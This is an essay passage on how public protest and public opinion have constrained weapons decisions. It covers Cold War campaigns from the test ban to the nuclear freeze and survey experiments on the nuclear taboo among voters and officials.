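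If a laboratory can easily replace a scientist who refuses, the case for refusing is weaker, but so is the objection that she is overruling the voters. Refusing may work when nobody can replace her, but then one unelected person has blocked a decision of an elected government. A public pledge is easier to defend when it leaves the decision with others. Congress remained free to fund missile defence whatever the physicists signed, and it gave the programme more money in 1987 than in 1986. AI company employees have since made public pledges over military contracts.

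## Case histories: public campaigns against particular weapons

A government can replace a physicist who refuses to build a weapon, but it still depends on its voters. Campaigners have tried to use this dependence by making politicians who support a weapon lose votes, allies or backing in the legislature. They had some success with the United States government during the Cold War, although it usually gave them something different from what they had asked for.

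### Judging whether pressure worked

A concession that comes soon after a protest is only weak evidence that the protest caused it, because governments also change course when they find technical faults, run short of money or lose an election. Private papers in which officials name the protest as a reason are better evidence. Even then, the weapon may have mattered so little to officials that they were glad of an excuse to drop it. Historians also need to check whether the government built another weapon instead.

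A government under pressure can cancel, delay, move or redesign a weapon, or merely change how it talks about it. Campaigners tend to count all of these as victories, while sceptics count only cancellation.

| Campaign | What protesters wanted | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1954–63 | An end to nuclear tests | Moved its tests underground | Relocation |
| Sentinel, 1967–69 | No nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes | Moved the planned sites and renamed the system | Relocation and redesign |
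| Biological weapons, 1969 | An end to chemical and biological weapons | Gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones | Cancellation of one of the two |
| Neutron bomb, 1977–81 | No production | Deferred production, then began it three years later | Delay |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980s | A halt to testing, making and fielding nuclear weapons | Softened its language, held talks and kept building | At first, mostly a change of words |

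These five campaigns can't show how often protest works, because they are among the best known. Historians have probably written less about campaigns that achieved nothing.

### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that exploded with 15 megatons of force, almost twice what its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. In 1959, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. By then the magazine editor Norman Cousins had helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned for all countries to stop testing.

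Officials discussed this pressure frankly among themselves. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified documents, quotes President Eisenhower telling his advisers in May 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the country wanted better nuclear weapons "at the cost of the moral isolation of the United States". Both men were thinking mainly of opinion abroad, and Dulles feared losing allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain. The Soviet Union had increased the pressure that March by announcing that it would stop testing. In August Eisenhower offered to stop too, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held no tests from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

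Negotiators failed to turn this pause into a permanent ban on all tests because they could not agree on inspections. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which might be earthquakes or underground explosions. They thought eight to ten visits a year would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Part of the American case rested on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

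In August 1963 the three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The treaty that campaigners celebrated was similar to one proposed in January 1959 by John McCone, who ran the nuclear weapons programme as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission under Eisenhower. McCone had wanted a way to go on testing underground, but Dulles told him the proposal was politically impossible. The military chiefs accepted the 1963 treaty on conditions that included further testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

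Wittner argues in *Looking Back* that Cousins was critical to the 1963 test ban treaty. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in April 1963 he spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a conciliatory speech and drafted part of it. Khrushchev liked the speech, and talks began in Moscow the next month. According to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, campaigners were also credited by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner later joined a public campaign himself, so he may have been generous to fellow activists.

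Burr and Montford give more weight to Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China worried him most, and his officials considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme. This fear explains why he wanted a ban, but not why he accepted one that allowed underground tests, which some of his advisers recognised a new nuclear state could use to develop its weapons. Public alarm about fallout fits the final terms better, since the treaty did little besides stop the fallout. But the deadlock over inspections would have led to much the same terms, because each side could detect atmospheric tests without inspections. Protest probably did more to start the talks and win ratification than to determine what the treaty covered.

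The benefit to public health was large. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But the arms race continued, and underground tests became routine. According to an article on ZNetwork, people lost interest in stopping them once fallout was no longer a major worry. France and China never signed the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

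### Sentinel becomes Safeguard

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to shoot down the few long-range missiles that China might soon have. The Army then named the first ten areas it would survey for bases, and eight were near major cities. One proposed site was an old fort inside Seattle that the city wanted for a park. The longer-range interceptor, Spartan, could fly about 400 miles, so its bases did not have to be that close to cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a detailed account of the protests, quotes a Pentagon official who said he had not foreseen the outcry.

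Much of the outcry began with a few physicists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. One of them, John Erskine, read in his local paper in October 1968 that the Army was considering missile sites nearby. He and his colleagues studied the missile system for two weeks and then called reporters. On 15 November Chicagoans read headlines about nuclear missiles in the western suburbs. In Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump, a woman collecting signatures said residents would rather keep the dump. All but about 25 of the nearly 400 people at a meeting there opposed the site. When the Army chose Libertyville, north of the city, the physicists handed out maps of the sixty square miles that an accidental explosion would flatten.

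More than 2,000 people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts. The next morning, a former Army research official who had attended warned the Pentagon that if other towns reacted like this, Congress might well have to cancel the Sentinel missile system. Congress was already hearing complaints. U.S. Congress' *Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System* (1969), the record of a House hearing on 15 January, lists representatives from Illinois and Washington state as witnesses and Melvin Laird as a member of the committee. Laird became defence secretary a week later and halted Sentinel on 6 February.

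The private record makes protest a likelier cause of the halt than the change of president. The halt came twelve weeks after the Chicago headlines, but also less than three weeks after President Nixon took office, and new presidents often review their predecessors' programmes. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) quotes Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, as saying that Laird stopped work "in order to pull the teeth of public criticism". *Amendments to FY 1970 Defense Budget* (Packard, 1969), a Pentagon paper comparing the options, listed reduced domestic criticism among the advantages of keeping interceptors out of major cities.

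The minutes of the National Security Council (1969) are evidence against this explanation. When Nixon's senior advisers discussed the redesign on 5 March, they talked about Soviet submarines, Chinese missiles, the budget and Congress, and nobody mentioned the suburbs. But the minutes are only rough notes, and by then the suburbs' complaints were reaching the White House through Congress. Five days later an aide told Nixon that Johnson's version of the system had no chance in the Senate, and that even a modified one would currently lose 58 to 42.

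Nixon announced the modified system, Safeguard, on 14 March. In his statement (White House, 1969), he acknowledged that Sentinel had been the subject of "very strong debate and controversy". Safeguard's main official purpose was now to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive, the missions were "essentially the same" as before, and Spinardi also considers the technical difference slight.

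The relocation did have a practical effect, however. In *Modified Sentinel System*, a secret memo to Nixon, Kissinger (1969) explained that radars more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the short-range interceptors needed to defend it. Moving the sites that far out would therefore make it very expensive to expand Safeguard into the heavy city defence that critics thought would provoke the Soviet Union. Kissinger also expected that if the sites stayed closer, critics would dismiss the move as an attempt to quieten the public.

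Many of the scientists thought this a hollow victory. They worried far more about the arms race than about an accident in the suburbs, and feared that hiding the missiles in remote places would make the system easier to build. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and the vice-president's vote saved it. But Congress kept questioning the programme, and in 1970 a Senate committee refused to approve four of the sites Nixon wanted. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each. Laird testified that he had accepted the limit because he no longer believed Congress would pay for the full system. One site opened in September 1975 and closed the following February, after the government had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 prices.

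Spinardi treats the closure as evidence against the idea that a big weapons programme becomes unstoppable. He finds it harder to explain why anyone approved Safeguard at all, given the doubts about whether it would work. Kissinger had privately conceded that critics were "generally correct" in saying that a heavy or sophisticated attack could defeat it. These weaknesses probably explain the cancellation better than the protests do, but earlier missile defence plans had similar weaknesses, and Congress kept funding them. A Pentagon study of newspapers found that some had turned against Sentinel when the Chicago protests began. So the suburban protesters got the sites moved and made Congress take the technical objections seriously.

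### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, traces the decision to a memo of 30 April in which Laird asked for a review because he expected growing criticism. The Vietnam War had made people angrier about chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, later urged wide publicity for any renunciation, to overcome a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Nixon clearly wanted public credit, and the day after the announcement Kissinger told White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this.

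Experts also advised against keeping the weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use. The president's scientific advisers had recommended destroying the stockpile. A retired general who had run the programme had claimed in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe, but the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons for that purpose.

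Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is the best evidence of what public pressure could achieve. Critics attacked chemical and biological weapons together, but the White House's decision memo, *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*, told officials to stop using the combined term. The United States would keep lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. The memo also exempted riot control agents and herbicides, which American forces were then using in Vietnam. Protest probably prompted the review and influenced its timing, but the government gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones because it saw more military value in the chemical ones.

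Even this cancellation was incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union's conduct is the main objection to treating Nixon's decision as an example of general restraint. In 1972 it joined the United States and more than 100 other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids members to possess these weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

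American campaigners could influence Nixon, but nobody could organise a similar campaign in Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspectors, so cheating was fairly safe, and the Soviet government kept its biological weapons programme secret for about twenty years.

The American renunciation may even have encouraged the Soviet programme, because a weapon is more attractive when a rival has given it up. Wampler suggests instead that Soviet officials were motivated by a suspicion that the United States had never really stopped. The CIA's secret stock and the continuing classified research on defence probably strengthened that suspicion. Defensive research can look like offensive research from outside, since scientists may need to make a germ to test a vaccine against it. If this was the motive, a more open American programme might have helped, though it is hard to believe that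 openness alone would have stopped the Soviet one.

The objection is stronger against the claim that public pressure can keep a capability from existing than against the claim that states can hold back from using one. No one has shown that the Soviet Union used its biological weapons in war. The United States also did not restart its own biological weapons programme in the 1980s, when it was accusing the Soviet Union of cheating. If rivalry alone had guided it, it would probably have responded in kind. American leaders may have felt bound by the norm against biological weapons, or they may have thought that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary.

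### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen weapon that kills mainly by radiation and causes less blast than other nuclear weapons. The United States wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in Germany. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, American and allied officials began developing the warhead in secret in the early 1970s, and the new Carter administration did not know it was in the budget. *The Washington Post* found it there in June 1977. It soon became known as the bomb that killed people but left buildings standing, and protesters marched in several West European countries.

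Military experts disagreed about the neutron bomb's value. Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* makes the case that an army could use it against tanks with less harm to nearby towns, so the threat to use it was more believable. Critics replied that this feature would tempt commanders to use it early and set off a wider nuclear war. In *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons*, Kaplan (1978) doubted that it was useful. An Army general quoted in Biddle's *Neutron Bomb* complained that people saw the weapon as drastically new when it was only part of a continual modernisation. If he was right, the army would have lost little by giving it up.

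Carter asked Congress to approve the weapon in July 1977, a month after the newspaper story, so the disclosure alone did not stop him. In April 1978 he deferred production, saying in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* (Carter, 1978) that his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. He also ordered new warheads for the Lance missile and the 8-inch gun that could take the neutron components later, which made his decision easy to reverse. President Reagan chose in 1981 to produce the weapons but keep them in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*.

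The protests preceded the deferral, but accounts differ on how they influenced it. A teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School repeats reports that Carter was partly put off by the bomb's public image. *The Neutron Bomb Affair*, based on Dutch, German and American documents, emphasises NATO alliance politics and calls the Netherlands the weak link. The Dutch defence minister resigned in March 1978 because his government would not reject the weapon outright. On this account, protesters influenced Carter indirectly, by making allied governments reluctant to accept a weapon that was useful only on their territory. Carter may also have held contradictory views that he never resolved. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them public reaction matters more than any discovery about how well the weapon worked.

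The Soviet government also campaigned against the neutron bomb, because its tanks were the target. InsideHook's *Inside a ‘$100 Million’ Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* quotes a 1977 CIA study that found the earliest sustained propaganda came from Moscow. Front groups then organised demonstrations from Istanbul to Lima, where their supporters mixed with genuine protesters. According to the study, the groups wanted to keep up the momentum and draw in non-communists, especially in Western Europe.

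The CIA had reason to look for Moscow's influence, and its count of broadcasts doesn't measure how many people the message persuaded. An American newspaper had broken the story, and people who lived where the bombs might explode had their own reason to be afraid. But the Soviet campaign makes it harder to tell how much of the pressure was spontaneous. It also shows how a rival can exploit restraint that depends on public pressure. The Soviet government could encourage protest in Amsterdam while suppressing it in Moscow, so open societies may give up weapons that closed ones keep.

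### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war helped her campaign grow. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes how Reagan remarked in October 1981 that a limited nuclear war was possible, and how the press reported a leaked plan for winning one. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that most of the public came to support a freeze and that the Democrats put it in their presidential platform.

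The White House took the campaign seriously. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) lists an April 1982 memo about the freeze from the national security adviser to James Baker, Reagan's chief of staff. Archivists had withheld the memo itself, so the list shows that senior officials discussed the freeze, but not whether it changed their minds. Reagan fought the campaign in public, claiming in November 1982 that "Soviet agents" had helped start it, and his officials lobbied Congress hard against the freeze.

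Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the Reagan administration adapted its arms control policy to the public mood. He quotes a conservative activist who complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". The clearest example is the argument over missiles in Europe. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, West European leaders pressed for talks in early 1981, and Reagan's advisers split over whether to hold them. That November Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse.

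The Soviet government did refuse, and the American missiles arrived in late 1983 despite enormous protests. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but later the same month it voted money for the new MX missile. Up to this point, the campaign had changed politicians' statements much more than their decisions about weapons.

Wittner makes a much stronger claim for the longer term, that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. By then the superpowers had scrapped their medium-range missiles, agreed to cut long-range ones and largely stopped testing. But the movement had faded after Reagan's re-election in 1984, and most of these changes followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* summarises a rival conservative explanation, that Reagan's military build-up and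 tough talk forced the Soviet Union to give way. The timing fits both explanations about equally well, but it fits the change of leader in Moscow better.

Reagan's offer on European missiles is still a good reason not to dismiss changes in what governments say. He made it partly to calm the public, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted much the same terms. After defending the proposal for six years, the American government could not easily reject it, and both countries destroyed weapons they had already fielded.

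## Experiments: how the public and decision-makers judge forbidden weapons

Protesters against fallout or the neutron bomb were unusually motivated, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else would accept in a war. Political scientists have tried to find out with survey experiments. More than 40% of the roughly ninety academic articles on the nuclear taboo in the past decade relied chiefly on surveys. The results are less comforting than the archival evidence. Many Americans who dislike nuclear weapons would still approve of using them to save American soldiers, and officials seem more willing to recommend a nuclear strike when they read that the public wants one.

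### From a terrorist laboratory to an Iranian city

Press, Sagan and Valentino's *Atomic Aversion* (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a laboratory where al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When told the two were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike, compared with about half when told it was twice as likely to succeed as the conventional one.

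Many respondents supported a nuclear strike when it had better odds of destroying a building, although a taboo is supposed to hold whatever the gain. The gain here was large, since the building might have produced a bomb for terrorists. People who opposed the strike seemed mostly to fear a precedent that would encourage other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear is about consequences, so it could disappear if the consequences looked better.

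Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then tried to recreate the choice that President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans a made-up news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. More than 10,000 American service members had already died. The president could send troops to take Tehran, in which case perhaps 20,000 more would die, or try to end the war by striking an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the strike was a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

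Almost 60% of respondents said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranian civilians, or 100 for each American soldier saved. According to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), an even larger share approved of killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs. Respondents were therefore willing to set aside both the norm against nuclear weapons and the rule against deliberately killing civilians.

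Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, notes that respondents preferred the strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 people, but not when it would kill 2 million. Some of those who approved of the deadlier strike would evidently support a president who ordered it, even though they would not have chosen it themselves. A president worried about a backlash would probably care more about how many people approve of a strike than about how many prefer it.

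Some people also had motives other than saving soldiers for supporting a nuclear strike. In another version of the experiment, the president could end the war by letting Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, stay on as a spiritual figure, with no political power but safe from prosecution. This would have spared both the soldiers and the civilians. Only 41.1% chose it, while 40.3% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Support for nuclear strikes was higher among people who approved of the death penalty, and a large majority of those who favoured a strike held the Iranian people partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Women were no more reluctant than men to support a strike.

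People in some other countries hold similar attitudes, which extend to strikes by foreign countries. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later compared four countries in an experiment and found the French about as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, the Israelis at least as willing and the British less so. For *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India, varying which country carried out the attack. Respondents supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner about as much as one by their own government. Schwartz writes in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% supported strikes by foreign countries, though none of the targets had nuclear weapons. This weakens one of the mechanisms that Tannenwald and Paul rely on, because a leader who expects allied publics to be horrified may be wrong, although a mistaken expectation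 can restrain a leader as easily as a correct one.

### Why polls and scenarios disagree

Ordinary polls give very different results. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area full of civilians. Stephen Herzog and two colleagues found that 65% of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons through the United Nations treaty that bans them. In *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) polled 802 Italians, and 81% said nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use.

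Battistelli and Farruggia think an ordinary poll records a detached opinion about a principle, whereas a scenario records a more emotional reaction to a particular threat. That seems right, but scenarios also test what people would give up for a principle they endorse in polls. People can sincerely want to abolish nuclear weapons and still want their own side to use one if the alternative is 20,000 dead soldiers.

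The scenarios also make the choice easier than it would be in a war. They usually give respondents two options and present the chance of success and the number of deaths as known facts, though real officials had no such figures. In Korea, doubts about whether atomic bombs would work on the battlefield did much to restrain officials, and an experiment that gives the bomb a 90% chance of success removes those doubts. The scenarios also end before anyone sees photographs of the victims or learns how other nuclear powers responded.

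Wording can also influence the answers. The four-country experiment described terrorists in Libya preparing a chemical attack. A nuclear strike had a 90% chance of destroying their laboratory, compared with 45% for a conventional strike. In the mock newspaper headline, the country's military chiefs said that a nuclear strike would double the chance of success. Battistelli and Farruggia consider the military leaders' supposed opinion highly influential. Some respondents may have deferred to the generals.

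Sagan and Valentino argue that their experiments probably understate support for nuclear use, because people reading a fictional story don't feel the anger and urgency that Americans felt in 1945. They may be right about anger, but a real war would also bring critics who would repeatedly and publicly argue against a nuclear strike. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticize most of this research for leaving out political stakes and context. They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents judged a policy together with the candidate and party behind it.

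*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues more fundamentally that theoretical flaws in this whole body of research limit how well it can explain why states have not used nuclear weapons. One reason to agree is that a taboo among leaders could survive without a taboo among voters. The experiments are good evidence of how changing a scenario alters people's answers, but the headline percentages are much less reliable because they depend on details the researchers chose.

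### Which arguments change people's minds

Two experiments suggest that public support for a strike depends partly on what people have in mind. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated part of the Iran experiment and found that support for bombing the city fell when respondents were reminded of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. This result concerns the conventional attack, so it is evidence for the norm protecting civilians and only indirectly for one against nuclear weapons. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that vivid descriptions of what a nuclear explosion does to people reduced both preference for a nuclear strike and approval of it.

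Both findings suggest that many people who approve of a strike have not thought much about what it involves. But respondents in each case heard only one side, whereas in a real crisis somebody would answer the lawyers by talking about American soldiers.

In 2025, Sagan and Valentino presented respondents with arguments for and against nuclear use together. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford research centre that Sagan helps direct, reports that counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect than the warning that an American nuclear strike would set a precedent for others. That warning significantly lowered support for nuclear use, even after respondents had read the counterargument. The same fear was prominent among opponents of nuclear use in 2013.

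Campaigners could use the precedent argument, but restraint that depends on it is less secure. The argument works by appealing to Americans' own safety, so it should be weaker when a strike seems unlikely to be copied, or after another state has already set the precedent.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose. It attributes part of the support for strikes to psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. This would help explain why respondents did not see 2 million deaths as twenty times as bad as 100,000. The effects were strongest among people with punitive attitudes, similar to what Sagan and Valentino had found with supporters of the death penalty.

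### Six kinds of weapon compared

Most of these experiments compare a nuclear weapon with a conventional one, so they cannot show whether people are especially averse to nuclear weapons or also dislike other kinds. Allison and colleagues compared six kinds of weapon. Their 1,046 respondents read that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might destroy a factory making weapons for enemy warships. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and picked one from each pair. Each strike was a random combination of weapon type, target country, a 65% or 95% chance of success, and "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" deaths.

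| Change to the strike | Average change in approval (5-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
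| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than going from some deaths to a massive number, although Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence and respondents also named casualties as their own strongest influence. The figures in the table imply an average rating of about 2.3 for a conventional strike with massive casualties and a 65% chance of success, and about 2.1 for a nuclear strike with fewer casualties and a 95% chance. So on average, people slightly preferred the deadlier and less reliable attack because it was not nuclear. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and another strike with a moderate chance, 76% rejected the nuclear strike.

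This is much better evidence for a special aversion than the earlier experiments. The results probably differ because respondents had more alternatives, the enemy could strike back with nuclear weapons, and a factory in someone else's war matters less than the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Respondents may therefore have felt a real aversion in both kinds of experiment, but given up less by acting on it in this one.

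Respondents may not have believed what they read, which is a weakness of the method. Raising the described death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" reduced approval of conventional strikes by 0.72 points but of nuclear strikes by only 0.30. Many people probably assumed that a nuclear bomb would kill huge numbers regardless of the description. If so, part of the apparent aversion to the weapon is an aversion to the deaths they expected from it.

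Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well. About 87% of respondents expected a significant counterattack after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one, yet they rated the two strikes very differently. But Allison and colleagues asked only how likely retaliation was, and people may have expected a far worse response to a chemical or nuclear attack.

Scholars disagree about which weapons people object to most. In an earlier experiment by Michal Smetana and colleagues, Americans objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associated gas with rogue states. It is clearer which weapons people object to least. Respondents treated cluster munitions more like ordinary bombs than like gas, and fewer than a third strongly supported banning them, although more than a hundred countries already do. They objected least to cyberattacks, though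 the small lead over conventional weapons in the approval ratings could be due to chance. A government that wanted to use an AI model to attack an enemy's computers would probably meet little of the revulsion that restrained Truman and Eisenhower, at least until such an attack visibly killed people.

Other experiments have covered autonomous weapons, which were not among the six. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that Americans' opposition to these weapons depended heavily on context. People became significantly more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later found that Americans preferred a drone with a human operator to an autonomous one, but much less strongly if the autonomous drone was less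 likely to misidentify its target.

If these experiments are right, campaigners should expect public opposition to shrink just when a government most wants the weapon. The objection that no machine, however accurate, should decide to kill a person seems to persuade fewer people than doubts about whether the machine works.

### Whether the war in Ukraine weakened the norm

Russian officials and commentators have repeatedly threatened nuclear strikes since February 2022, and many experts worried that this would make the idea seem normal. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026) tested for a change by repeating selected experiments from before the invasion, with 13,200 respondents in all, and running paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. Using the same scenario before and after the invasion tests normalisation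 much better than comparing surveys that used different scenarios. It can't isolate the effect of Russia's threats, though, because much else happened in those years, including a war in Gaza that may have altered how people think about civilian deaths.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises an experiment by Smetana and Michal Onderco on a representative sample of Russians. Approval of using nuclear weapons against NATO was about the same as before the invasion, and disapproval was similar whether the imagined war was over Crimea or the Baltic states.

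Smetana and Onderco suggest that Russians had become more used to the idea of nuclear use but also more worried that NATO would retaliate, and that these two changes may have cancelled each other out in the polls. If so, the norm against nuclear use weakened while the poll numbers held steady, and disapproval could fall quickly if Russians stopped fearing retaliation. Russians also have good reason to be careful about what they tell pollsters during a war, but prominent Russians have called for strikes so often that this caution would not obviously push answers towards disapproval.

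### What officials do with a poll

Public opinion on these weapons would matter little if leaders ignored it. The archives suggest that some took it into account. In 1953, Dulles told Eisenhower that world opinion ruled out using atomic weapons for the time being. But the archives can't show what Dulles would have advised if the public had favoured using them. Between October 2024 and January 2025, four political scientists tested whether public opinion influences decision-makers by giving politicians and officials fictional polls.

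The researchers surveyed 103 sitting members of the British parliament, and 420 American and 406 British government employees who worked on policy. Each participant played the national security adviser to the president or prime minister and read secret memos about three crises. In each memo, the researchers randomly varied only whether more than 80% of the public supported or opposed a nuclear response.

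In the first crisis scenario, Iran killed about 4,700 American or British troops and 6,100 local civilians in missile attacks that included nerve agents. The president or prime minister had publicly threatened a devastating nuclear response if Iran used chemical weapons. Participants could recommend a limited nuclear strike, which had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would cause significant collateral damage, or a large conventional strike, which had a moderate chance and would cause less damage. Participants also read in the memo that the government was divided. The table shows how many said they were likely to advise the nuclear strike, and how many thought their leader was likely to prefer it.

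| Participants | Would advise it: public opposed | Would advise it: public in favour | Leader would prefer it: public opposed | Leader would prefer it: public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American officials | 34% | 57% | 48% | 67% |
| British officials | 26% | 42% | 37% | 59% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% | 23% | 36% |

The effect on officials' advice was far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on MPs is weaker because each group had only about 50. Their 16-point shift just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. But it matches the shift among British officials and fits earlier experiments on conventional force. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that reported public support raised British MPs' backing for military patrols in the South China Sea by 19 points. Michael Tomz and two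 colleagues found a 16-point effect on Israeli legislators' support for strikes in Lebanon.

In the second crisis, North Korea fired nuclear missiles at an American or British naval force and at the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 40,000 people. Participants again chose between nuclear and conventional strikes, this time to destroy North Korea's nuclear weapons. Public support raised the share who would advise a nuclear strike by only 9 to 11 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant only among British officials. Public opinion may still have influenced the other groups, since their answers moved in the same direction and the groups were small.

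Opinion probably had less influence here because many participants had already made up their minds on other grounds. These governments' doctrines have long threatened nuclear retaliation, whereas someone has to justify using nuclear weapons first against a country that has none. Support for the nuclear option started higher in the North Korean case, which left fewer people undecided. North Korea could also fire again, so an adviser had urgent military reasons either to destroy its remaining missiles or to avoid provoking their launch, and a poll has little bearing on either. Participants may also have felt that the taboo no longer protected anything once North Korea had broken it.

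The experiment can't show which of these reasons is correct, because the researchers randomised the poll but not the crisis. The two crises differed in who had used nuclear weapons first, but also in the enemy, the number of dead and the weapon that killed them. A better test would keep the enemy and the death toll the same and change only whether the first attack was nuclear.

In the third crisis, Pakistan dropped four small nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, and participants judged whether India's prime minister was likely to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When the Indian public supported retaliation, the share who thought it likely rose from 61% to 82% among American officials, 58% to 83% among British officials and 64% to 77% among MPs. So participants expected public opinion to sway a foreign leader's decision to retaliate, although it had little effect on what they recommended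 for their own country. This gives a government a reason to cultivate public support for nuclear use, because that support makes its threats more believable. But voters who come to support the threat may also expect their leaders to carry it out.

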